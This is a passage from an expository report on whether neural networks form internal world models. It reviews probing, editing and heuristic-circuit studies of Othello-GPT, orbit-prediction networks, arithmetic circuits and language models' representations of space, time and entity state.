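Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal next. On the middle three of the five squares, for example, the walker has the same legal moves: left, right or stay. The Othello network's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of states with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network showed a gap like this on both tasks. Networks trained to output the whole Othello board often produced boards that contained mistakes but had exactly the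 right legal moves. The taxi network's harmless mix-ups between similar intersections follow the same pattern.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to predict moves, since the networks had similar designs and learned from the same number of games. The random labels may be part of the explanation. A network that represents individual discs is likely to generalise between boards that differ by only a disc or two, which is usually sensible but lowers the different-state score. The activations also contain information about recent moves, and with only 100 examples in the extra training, the network may learn to use that information instead of the board. A low score therefore shows that the network doesn't readily generalise by board, but the network could still encode the board.

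Vafa and colleagues got a very different result when they trained the same networks on labels that depend on the board in a sensible way. These labels were the answers to three questions about the discs.

| Question | Accuracy with no earlier training (%) | Accuracy after learning to predict moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5 | 96.5 |
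| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Learning to predict moves helped with all three, although it had not improved either score on the inductive bias probe. We would expect this kind of transfer from a network that represents the board.

Vafa and colleagues nevertheless argue that networks with better scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into a ratio (the same-state score divided by 1 minus the different-state score) and report correlations of between 0.46 and 0.97 with performance on the three questions. But they give only the size of each correlation, not its sign. If we recalculate the correlations with accuracy from their published figures for all ten networks, the sizes match but all three are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse on the new tasks. Much of this is due to one untrained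 network with an extreme score, but without it the correlation for the question about which colour has more discs is still about −0.55. These results therefore don't support using the scores to predict transfer.

### Absent, or hard to reach?

If a network does badly after further training, we know only that this training method, with these examples, didn't produce the right answers. For example, gravity pulls a planet straight towards its star, so the direction of the force depends only on where the two bodies are now. The network's input included those positions, but the network didn't learn to use them for the new task.

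In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified one likely cause, which is how Vafa and colleagues coded the coordinates. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn during training which bins are close together. In the released network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clumps. If nearby positions have dissimilar lists, a network that learns the force at one position may not apply it to the next.

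In a simpler test, on a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall in R² about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for that. Using fewer bins helps, as does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

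They call the poor map a "deal breaker", since a network can't calculate the force without knowing the distance. That seems too strong, because later layers could build a better map than the one in the token codes. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence that later layers do this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They trained a network of the same size on orbits, then tried several ways of obtaining the force from it, testing each on systems outside the training range.

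| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout of the input | 0.45 |
| Linear readout of the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 |
| Further training of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues argue that the extra training destroys the structure it is supposed to reveal. Vafa and colleagues did that training on data in which every star had the same mass, so the examples covered a much narrower range than the original orbits. The correlation with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15 in the neurons that changed most. This is a partial loss, though Internò and colleagues call it "erasure".

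Their evidence that the original network encoded Newton's law is also weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. They didn't include an untrained network among their controls or edit the activations to see whether the network used the force. When they ran symbolic regression on the readout, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, while the simplest, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that gets stronger with distance.

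Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used a similar readout to look for acceleration in the activations of four networks and recovered almost none of it. The normalised error was about 0.99, where always answering zero would give 1. These networks were about the same size but learned from 100,000 orbits rather than 10 million, and they predicted a planet's movement relative to its star rather than its absolute position. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

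Christou and colleagues also trained one network on both positions and forces. They then gave it a new output for force and trained it further on 25 force values per orbit. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and true force directions was 0.28, compared with 0.34 for a network with no earlier training on forces. So a network can predict forces badly after the extra training even if its earlier training included them directly. The evidence would be stronger if the network had learned the forces well the first time, but similar networks predicted them poorly in a separate test.

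Further training can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues studied networks trained to simulate a supernova, which they predicted badly. Linear readouts of the energy from the unchanged networks had a correlation of about 0.2 at best with the true values. After further training of a whole network, the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned the energy from the new examples. Comparison with an untrained network guards against crediting the original network with what it learned later, which is why the Othello questions are more convincing.

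Vafa and colleagues could reply that people usually adapt these networks by training them further, so a structure that disappears when they do is of little use. That is a good reason to measure how a network and a training method work together. But a world model only has to contribute to the network's original output, so a network could have one that further training fails to use.

### Long and short contexts

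Liu and colleagues then trained networks that received positions as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the training inputs, because otherwise the network's own errors built up and its planets fell into the sun or flew off. In every orbit GM was 1 and the positions were 0.2 units of time apart. The researchers varied the context, meaning the number of past positions the network could use, and fitted linear probes for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and for the strength and components of the force.

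| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the network with the long context Keplerian and the one with the short context Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to errors in individual positions. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore not favour the Newtonian network, even though it encodes force better.

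Finding the force in the two-position network is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + r″(t) Δt²

where r is the planet's position and r″ is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends the path towards the sun.

A planet moves in a circular orbit with a radius of 1 and a speed of 1, and its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), but it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference is about 0.04 towards the sun, and dividing by Δt², which is also 0.04, gives an acceleration of about 1, the correct value.

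A network that predicts well from two positions has to produce this difference. We can recover the acceleration from a weighted sum of the network's inputs and output, so finding the acceleration inside the network adds little to knowing that its predictions are accurate. The approximation fails when a planet moves a long way in one step, as it does near the sun on a very elongated orbit, so the network must do something more complicated there.

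The force code also leaves out the sun's mass. Because GM is always 1, the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, and the network never has to learn how it varies with mass. Two positions wouldn't be enough to find the mass anyway, because it takes three to measure the acceleration, which is then multiplied by r² to get GM. If the sun's mass doubled, the Newtonian network would soon bend the path by only half the right amount at every step, and so would wrongly answer the what-if question that distinguishes Newton's law from Kepler's ellipses.

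### Telling an ellipse from a force

For a single planet and a known GM, the ellipse and the planet's motion contain the same information. The formula for 1/a gives the size of the ellipse from the position and speed, and similar formulas give its shape and orientation. The calculation also works in reverse, so at r = 1 on an ellipse with 1/a = 0.79, the speed must be √(2 − 0.79) = 1.1. A probe can show which description can be read from the activations as a weighted sum, but in each network the other description could also be read this way fairly well. Liu and colleagues didn't edit either code, so we don't know which one the predictions depend on.

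We could find out by knocking the planet off course. Suppose a collision slows our planet from 1.1 to 0.9 without changing the sun. The semi-major axis falls from 1.27 to 0.84, so the positions in the network's context lie on two ellipses. A network that fits a single ellipse to all 100 positions should make errors until the old ones drop out of its context, while a network that relies on the latest motion should recover within a few steps. The test would be uninformative for the two-position network, which would recover automatically because its context holds only the latest two positions.

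The long-context network might also fail only because it had never seen a collision. Editing the network's activations avoids that problem. A researcher could change the activations that encode the ellipse so that a probe reads 0.84 instead of 1.27, then check whether the predicted positions follow the smaller orbit. The researcher could do the same with the activations that encode force.

Doubling the sun's mass would be a harder test. The network would need training on orbits around stars of different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, and at least three positions in its context. It would have to infer the new mass from how sharply the path bends and combine it with the planet's current position and speed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian network would still work in conditions unlike its training data, but this is speculation because they tested neither a changed mass nor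 a collision.

Christou and colleagues tested their networks on stars of twice the mass, but kept the mass constant during each orbit. They first trained the networks further to predict force on ordinary orbits, then applied them to the heavier stars without more training. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.27 for the plain network and from 0.54 to 0.41 for the best of nine versions. This is a poor test of whether a network has learned how force depends on mass, because cosine similarity compares only direction, and the direction of the force at a given position is the same whatever the star's mass. Even the ordinary orbits had a star about a hundred times heavier than any in the original training.

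They also tested the network on four planets that exert no pull on one another, so each should move as it would alone. For the version that predicts movement relative to the star, the mean squared error rose from 0.26 with one planet to 104 with four (in squared astronomical units; one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Assuming that the planets stood still would have given an error of 97. But the network had seen only one planet at a time in training, so the longer list of positions, rather than the physics, may have caused the larger error. This test would be fairer on Vafa and colleagues' network, which trained on systems of up to ten planets.

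## Is a large collection of local rules a world model?

The orbit network predicted force poorly, and its predictions seemed to follow no simple law. But a network can be right nearly all the time without relying on a single law. It might compute the position in a game from thousands of narrow rules, each of which applies only in certain situations and is sometimes wrong.

Local rules complicate the contrast between a model and a fit, because each one lies somewhere between a row of the tic-tac-toe lookup table and the grid program's single procedure. A local rule covers many games that never occurred in training, but it applies to only part of the board.

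### Small rules for a large board

The probes and edits on Othello-GPT didn't show how it computes the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. In the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for both steps in individual neurons. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 2,048 neurons in each. Each neuron combines the activations it receives and adds something to the result.

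One rule in the earliest layers applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the move has probably trapped discs along that row. Sometimes it hasn't, and B4 or C4 is still "mine". Later layers correct the code for those squares, but it takes longer to settle.

The rules for legal moves are tidier. There are 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a move legal, counting every direction from each of the 64 squares. Lin and colleagues found that neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. One neuron often detects several patterns that make the same move legal. Removing a single neuron usually had little effect, lowering the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average.

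*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, extended the search with decision trees. Each tree predicts a neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the corresponding trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

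They also removed only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that can make H3 legal. This should affect the model's prediction for H3 when that diagonal makes the move legal, but not when a row or column does.

| Effect on the move's probability | Removed pattern makes it legal | Another pattern makes it legal |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below a tenth of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
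| Falls below a hundredth | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The neurons affect the moves that their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so something else in the network must also support it.

The evidence about how the network flips discs is weaker. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) matched neurons to rules for flipping a certain number of discs in a certain direction, then removed every neuron except those whose rules applied to the latest move. With only those neurons, the network flipped discs no more accurately than with none, except in later layers, where many neurons remained. This is mild evidence against the rule account, but Maar tested only one kind of rule and warns of a possible bug in the code.

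Maar also found that the network copies much of the board from earlier moves. For each disc, it takes roughly a weighted average of the colours it computed earlier, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This lets it correct some earlier mistakes.

### Arithmetic by rough rules

Language models seem to do simple arithmetic in a similar way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each rule also raises the probability of many wrong answers, but enough rules support 158 to make it the most likely answer.

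About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule, though they counted any overlap above 60 per cent as a match. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

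Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied neither memorise answers to arithmetic problems nor use a robust algorithm. But these models process numbers such as 226 as single tokens, so they can't add column by column unless they first separate the digits. The researchers acknowledge that models processing one digit at a time might work differently.

Later research has found evidence for both rules and general procedures. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one camp that has found signs of algorithms, such as adding numbers by rotation or passing carries from one column to the next, and another that has found bags of heuristics. Algorithms and heuristics can be hard to tell apart. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One mechanism gives a rough sum of 92, while others compute the last digit, 5, and the last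 two digits, 95. The rough sum and the last digit would be enough to get the answer, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. The formula worked for two models but failed for Google's Gemini Pro. When the prompt made the models follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, it worked for all three. This is indirect evidence that Gemini Pro may have been using different methods for different lengths, even though it could follow a single one when told to.

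### One procedure for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a much more unified method in a small one-layer network. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle

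angle = 360° × k × a / 113

At frequency 14, 55 is at about 293° and 71 is at about 287°. The network adds the angles using

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for the sine. The total is 580°, which is the same as 220° after a full turn, and 13 is also at 220°. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

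The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The correct answer scores 1, but at frequency 14 the number 21 scores almost as much, because it is eight steps away and eight steps nearly complete a turn. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. The table weights the frequencies equally, although the network's own weights differ somewhat.

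| Answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 2.59 |

Every wrong answer has a total of 29 or less. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the real network's predictions worse, while removing everything else reduced its prediction error by 70 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised them and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The circular method had been developing gradually for thousands of passes before that, and the sudden rise came as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

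### Are the rules really separate?

Even this procedure combines five partial calculations, none of which is reliable alone. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that several apparently different methods for modular addition are versions of one algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining partial ones. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar but less exact.

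A network's method can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to need a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mixture becomes simple if we relabel the numbers by a kind of logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

A comment on the *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* post similarly objects that someone who saw only a network's local checks might mistake one algorithm for a mass of unrelated rules. A short program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and directions, so running it involves a long series of local checks. A network has to make many of those checks at once.

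This is a good objection for the 1,036 patterns, since one sentence can describe how to generate them all. It is less convincing for the A4 rule, a shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer. We may also be able to summarise the neurons with a rule that the network doesn't contain. Deleting diagonals from a program's list of directions would remove every diagonal check, but in a network with separate neurons for each pattern, the same change might require hundreds of edits. Lin and colleagues think Othello-GPT's rules are probably independent, but they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them.

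### Does a model have to be unified?

Some philosophers think that we explain facts by unifying them. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of facts we have to accept as basic. For instance, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for both the gas law and how fast different gases spread. Philip Kitcher later developed this idea, arguing that the best explanations derive many conclusions by using a few patterns of argument again and again.

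By Kitcher's standard, the rule for legal moves explains more than a list of 1,036 patterns. But that standard applies to explanations, and a network can keep track of a board without containing a good explanation of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple relation between the activations and the board, which can exist even if the network computes the board in a complicated way.

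In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argues that scientific laws form a patchwork rather than a unified system, with each law holding only under suitable conditions. Mechanics is very accurate for planets, but nobody can use it to predict where a banknote will land after the wind blows it across a city square. If the best available account of the world is a patchwork, we can't dismiss a network's model just for being a patchwork too.

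Her argument is most useful for subjects that have no known general law, which include much of what people write about. It doesn't explain the patchwork in Othello-GPT. One short rule covers every legal move in Othello, so the patchwork comes from the network and its training rather than from the game.

Beckmann and Queloz allow for both kinds of network by dividing understanding into three tiers:

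- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, such as descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a procedure that generates them, as in modular addition.

They also argue that large networks usually run several mechanisms in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. A model may therefore have a sound general method but produce an answer determined by other mechanisms. For example, some models contain a mechanism that handles logical form correctly, yet they are less likely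 to accept a valid argument if its content is implausible.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people value simple principles partly because they can't hold a thousand rules in working memory. Networks don't have this limitation, so a lack of simplicity needn't mean a lack of understanding. But a general procedure also takes less data to learn. The modular addition network could answer nearly all the pairs it had never seen. A network that learns a separate rule for each pattern has few examples from which to learn the rules for rare patterns.

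### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even a perfect record of states can fall short of human understanding. They use "world model" more broadly than this report does, to include the rules for how states change.

Douglas Hofstadter describes a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. Someone enters a number by placing that many dominoes in a row, and the falling chains test whether it is prime. If the number is 641, a certain domino never falls. The fact that 641 is prime explains this much better than a domino-by-domino account, in which that domino stayed up because its neighbours never fell either, and so on back through the whole machine.

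Gupta and Pruthi's second example is mathematical proof. Euclid showed that no finite list of primes is complete by multiplying all the primes on the list and adding 1. Dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. A reader could check every step without seeing why anyone would think of constructing that number. Similarly, following Karl Popper, they argue that understanding Bohr's theory of the atom takes more than picturing its electron orbits. In their view, we also need to know that he proposed the orbits to explain why atoms give off light only at certain wavelengths.

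One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any abstraction they like, no evidence could count against the idea of world models. This is a fair criticism of states that researchers add after the fact, but they can test whether a particular network represents primality. They could fit a probe for primality in a network that predicts the dominoes, edit the representation it finds, and check whether the network then predicts that a different chain will fall.

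The examples do show that tracking a state differs from understanding why it comes about. A network could detect all 1,036 Othello patterns without representing what they have in common. That would limit its understanding of the game, but it could still have a world model in the sense of an internal board that it uses to predict moves.

### Two tests for a patchwork

A collection of local rules should count as a world model if the rules contribute to one shared state that later computation uses, and if they agree with each other on new cases.

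Suppose some neurons in an Othello network check columns and others check diagonals, and both groups depend on the colour of the disc on D4. If they share one representation of that disc, editing it changes the moves the network predicts as legal along both the column and the diagonal. If each group has its own representation, editing only one leaves the network treating D4 as black along the column and white along the diagonal. The representations would then be more like separate rows of a lookup table.

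Othello-GPT does well on the first test, because edits to the board code changed almost the whole list of legal moves correctly. Singh and colleagues also looked for a second copy of the board. After layer 5, a linear probe read the squares with 99.4 per cent accuracy. When they erased the directions it used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, no better than chance. So that layer apparently has no spare linear copy, although it could have a nonlinear one. They didn't report how the erasure affected the network's moves, which would show more directly whether the later rules depend on this copy.

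The edits to boards that no legal game can reach are good evidence of agreement, but they tested only the rules that turn a board into legal moves. The shortcuts that compute the board need a different test, such as legal games chosen so that many shortcuts fail at once. Lin and colleagues suggest checking whether the network's rare illegal predictions come from cases like these.

The arithmetic rules are harder to judge. Many of them directly raise the probability of certain answers, so they mainly share the answer itself. Nikankin and colleagues could read that answer from the activations starting about halfway through the network, but any network that answers correctly must contain it by the end. The same is true of modular addition, where the state on the circles is the sum the network must output. Modular addition is therefore weak evidence of a world model, even though its procedure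 is the most unified one here. Othello-GPT's patchwork of rules is much stronger evidence.

In arithmetic, a carry would be more informative to look for, because the answer doesn't reveal it. Both 27 + 64 and 41 + 50 make 91, but only the first needs a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) tries to infer variables such as column sums and carries from language models' activations. Finding a carry would not be enough, since the apparent carry in Llama 3.1 seemed to have little effect on its answers.

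## What has been found in language models trained on ordinary text?

Researchers who study Othello networks can calculate the true board after any list of moves and compare it with a network's activations. They can't do this for ordinary text, because there is no complete record of everything that even one news story may involve, such as a city, a court case and a quarrel between ministers. They therefore pick something they can check, such as where a city is or what a box contains. A language model also learns about many subjects at once, so we should expect at most local world models, which cover only some of the situations that text describes.

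Text also tends to state facts directly. A list of Othello moves never states that the disc on D4 is white, but many sentences say that Lyon is in France. A network could learn a lot about Lyon from the words that appear near its name.

### A map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether linear probes could use a language model's activations to predict the coordinates of a place or the date associated with a person, work or headline. They used the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with lists of places in the United States and New York City, of songs, films and books, and of newspaper headlines. They fitted the probes to the activations at the last token of each name, in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and six smaller models from the Pythia family. The table gives R² on names left out of the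 fitting.

| What the probe predicts | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date, newspaper headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

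Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this result could arise even if the network represented only which country a place is in. The probe could learn during fitting where each country lies, put every French town at the centre of France, and still score well. To test this, they left out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe. For the largest model, about 16 per cent of other places' predicted positions were then closer to a place's true position than its own prediction was. The figure was 7 per cent when they included the country, and random guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to put the omitted countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark treat as weak evidence that the network represents more than country membership.

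They edited activations only in the smallest Llama 2, where one neuron tracks release dates. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. That is some evidence that the model uses its information about dates, though three works make a very small test.

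For places, Gurnee and Tegmark only switched neurons off. When they switched off one neuron, the ten predictions that worsened most were all about climate, such as the classification of a tropical town's weather. When they switched off another, several of the ten were for sentences that should have ended in "Europe". These neurons evidently matter for text about certain regions. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not move a city on the model's internal map and check whether its answers about the city's neighbours or time zone changed to match, which would have been the equivalent of changing a disc in Othello-GPT.

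### How much of the map is in word counts

Places in the same region share a language, a climate and a history, so their names appear near similar words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a probe performs with only this kind of information about nearby words. He used static word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that summarise which other words a word appears near. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and the vector for a longer name is the average of its words' vectors. Linear probes using these vectors instead of activations reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death on Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

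The words responsible are often easy to recognise. Names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of places further west are closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue".

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two people or towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. Each of these summarises the words around links to the article and the article's connections to other articles. The comparison below covers the places and people that have such a vector.

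| | R² for latitude, longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The comparison favors the article vectors, because each one already belongs to the right Paris or the right Henry. Their results still show that fixed associations between words are enough to produce a score that could be taken as evidence of a map. R² can also be high without any information about where places lie within their countries. Putting every place at the average position of its country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than either language model.

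A map should also get the order of places within a country right. The correlation between true and predicted latitude within countries was only 0.35 for Llama 2, against 0.06 for the averaged word vectors. But the activations contain more than this result suggests. When Barenholtz removed everything he could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation rose to 0.55. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, it fell only to 0.46. So Llama 2 seems to have some local geography that these word vectors lack.

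When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than if it had guessed the average position each time. This is weaker evidence against a map than it seems, because the map may be curved, and a linear probe that fits one part of a curved sheet may go badly wrong on another. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes the maps in language models as curved sheets and traces their shapes to simple correlations between words. The paper proves this link for word vectors and finds that its predictions carry over to larger models.

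Given Barenholtz's baseline, a high probe score doesn't show that a model has learned anything beyond the statistics of text. He doesn't conclude that language models have no world model, and his results wouldn't support that. The network may have acquired its map from word associations, and a map can be useful whatever its origin. The largest model he tested was the smallest Llama 2, so the comparison may look different for current models.

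The baseline applies to other facts too. Researchers at Anthropic read characters' emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never name the emotion. Barenholtz tested static vectors on stories that another model wrote to the same instructions. Classification from these vectors was correct 41 to 51 per cent of the time across twelve emotions, compared with 8 per cent for uniform guessing. The Anthropic researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing its activations, and the static-vector result does not bear on that evidence.

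### Moving around the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) along a curve. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop, with the days in order. The model's output has a similar shape, because it gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days on either side.

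Replacing the model's activations with points along the loop from Monday to Thursday changed the most likely answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving in a straight line between the same two points made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. If the loop were a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday would be 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the line between them would be less than a quarter of the radius from the centre. The model's activations are rarely that close to the centre in normal use.

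The experiment also worked for months, letters and ages. It is good evidence that the model's output depends on the shape of its activations. It also gives a reason for caution about failed edits. An edit may fail even if the network uses the variable, because adding a straight direction may push the network into a state it never normally enters.

But it is limited as evidence of a world model in the same way as modular addition. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct answer and edited them at layer 28 of 32, so they were largely moving the answer itself.

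### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights on scenes that exist only in the text, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly, but the text states those relations in words such as "above", so this shows little more than that the network retained those words.

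If the network represents space internally, its direction for "above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of its directions for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues found that the two differed by 6 degrees on average after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, but by 67 degrees in the full activations. The reduction may have removed irrelevant detail, but vectors are also much more likely to line up by chance in three dimensions than in thousands. A comparison with unrelated words would have helped to separate these explanations.

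They then added each direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was.

| Added direction | Model gives that direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this internal space. But they counted any answer containing the right word as a success, so a direction that only makes the word "above" more likely would also succeed. A harder test would be to edit the cup's position from above the table to below it, then ask which object is on top or what the cup would hit if it fell. To pass, the same edit would have to produce a different word in each answer.

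### Boxes and swaps

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reported early evidence that networks trained on text track how things change as a story goes on. The activations of BART and T5 contained approximate and often mistaken records of the properties and relations of things in a text, and these records influenced what the networks wrote next.

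Newer work gives a less clear picture. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2, CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, without further training, using texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of every box, then adds steps such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

If a network updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, a probe at the end of the text should find every object's location. In the 13-billion-weight CodeLlama, such probes were right about objects in the text less than 30 per cent of the time (chance is about 12 per cent). Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box named at the end were right nearly 90 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). If the network replayed the steps one by one, that box's earlier contents would show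 up in earlier layers, but they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network gathers the relevant facts all at once when it reaches the question.

When the text removes an object from a box, the network attaches a tag to the object that makes the network less likely to name it at all. This should cause errors if the text then puts the same object in another box. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict new kinds of mistake, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

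Othello-GPT needs the state of most of the board at every move, because any square might matter to the next move. A network that reads about boxes can wait until the question names a box before working out what that box contains. This may be an efficient way to predict text, but it means the network has no running record of what is in each box, at least in a form that these linear probes could find.

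Networks can learn to combine changes more systematically when trained on a task that requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so six rounds are enough for 64 rearrangements. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combines rearrangements in the same way. Both methods let a network with few layers follow many changes. But the models were trained on the task itself, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn either method from ordinary text.

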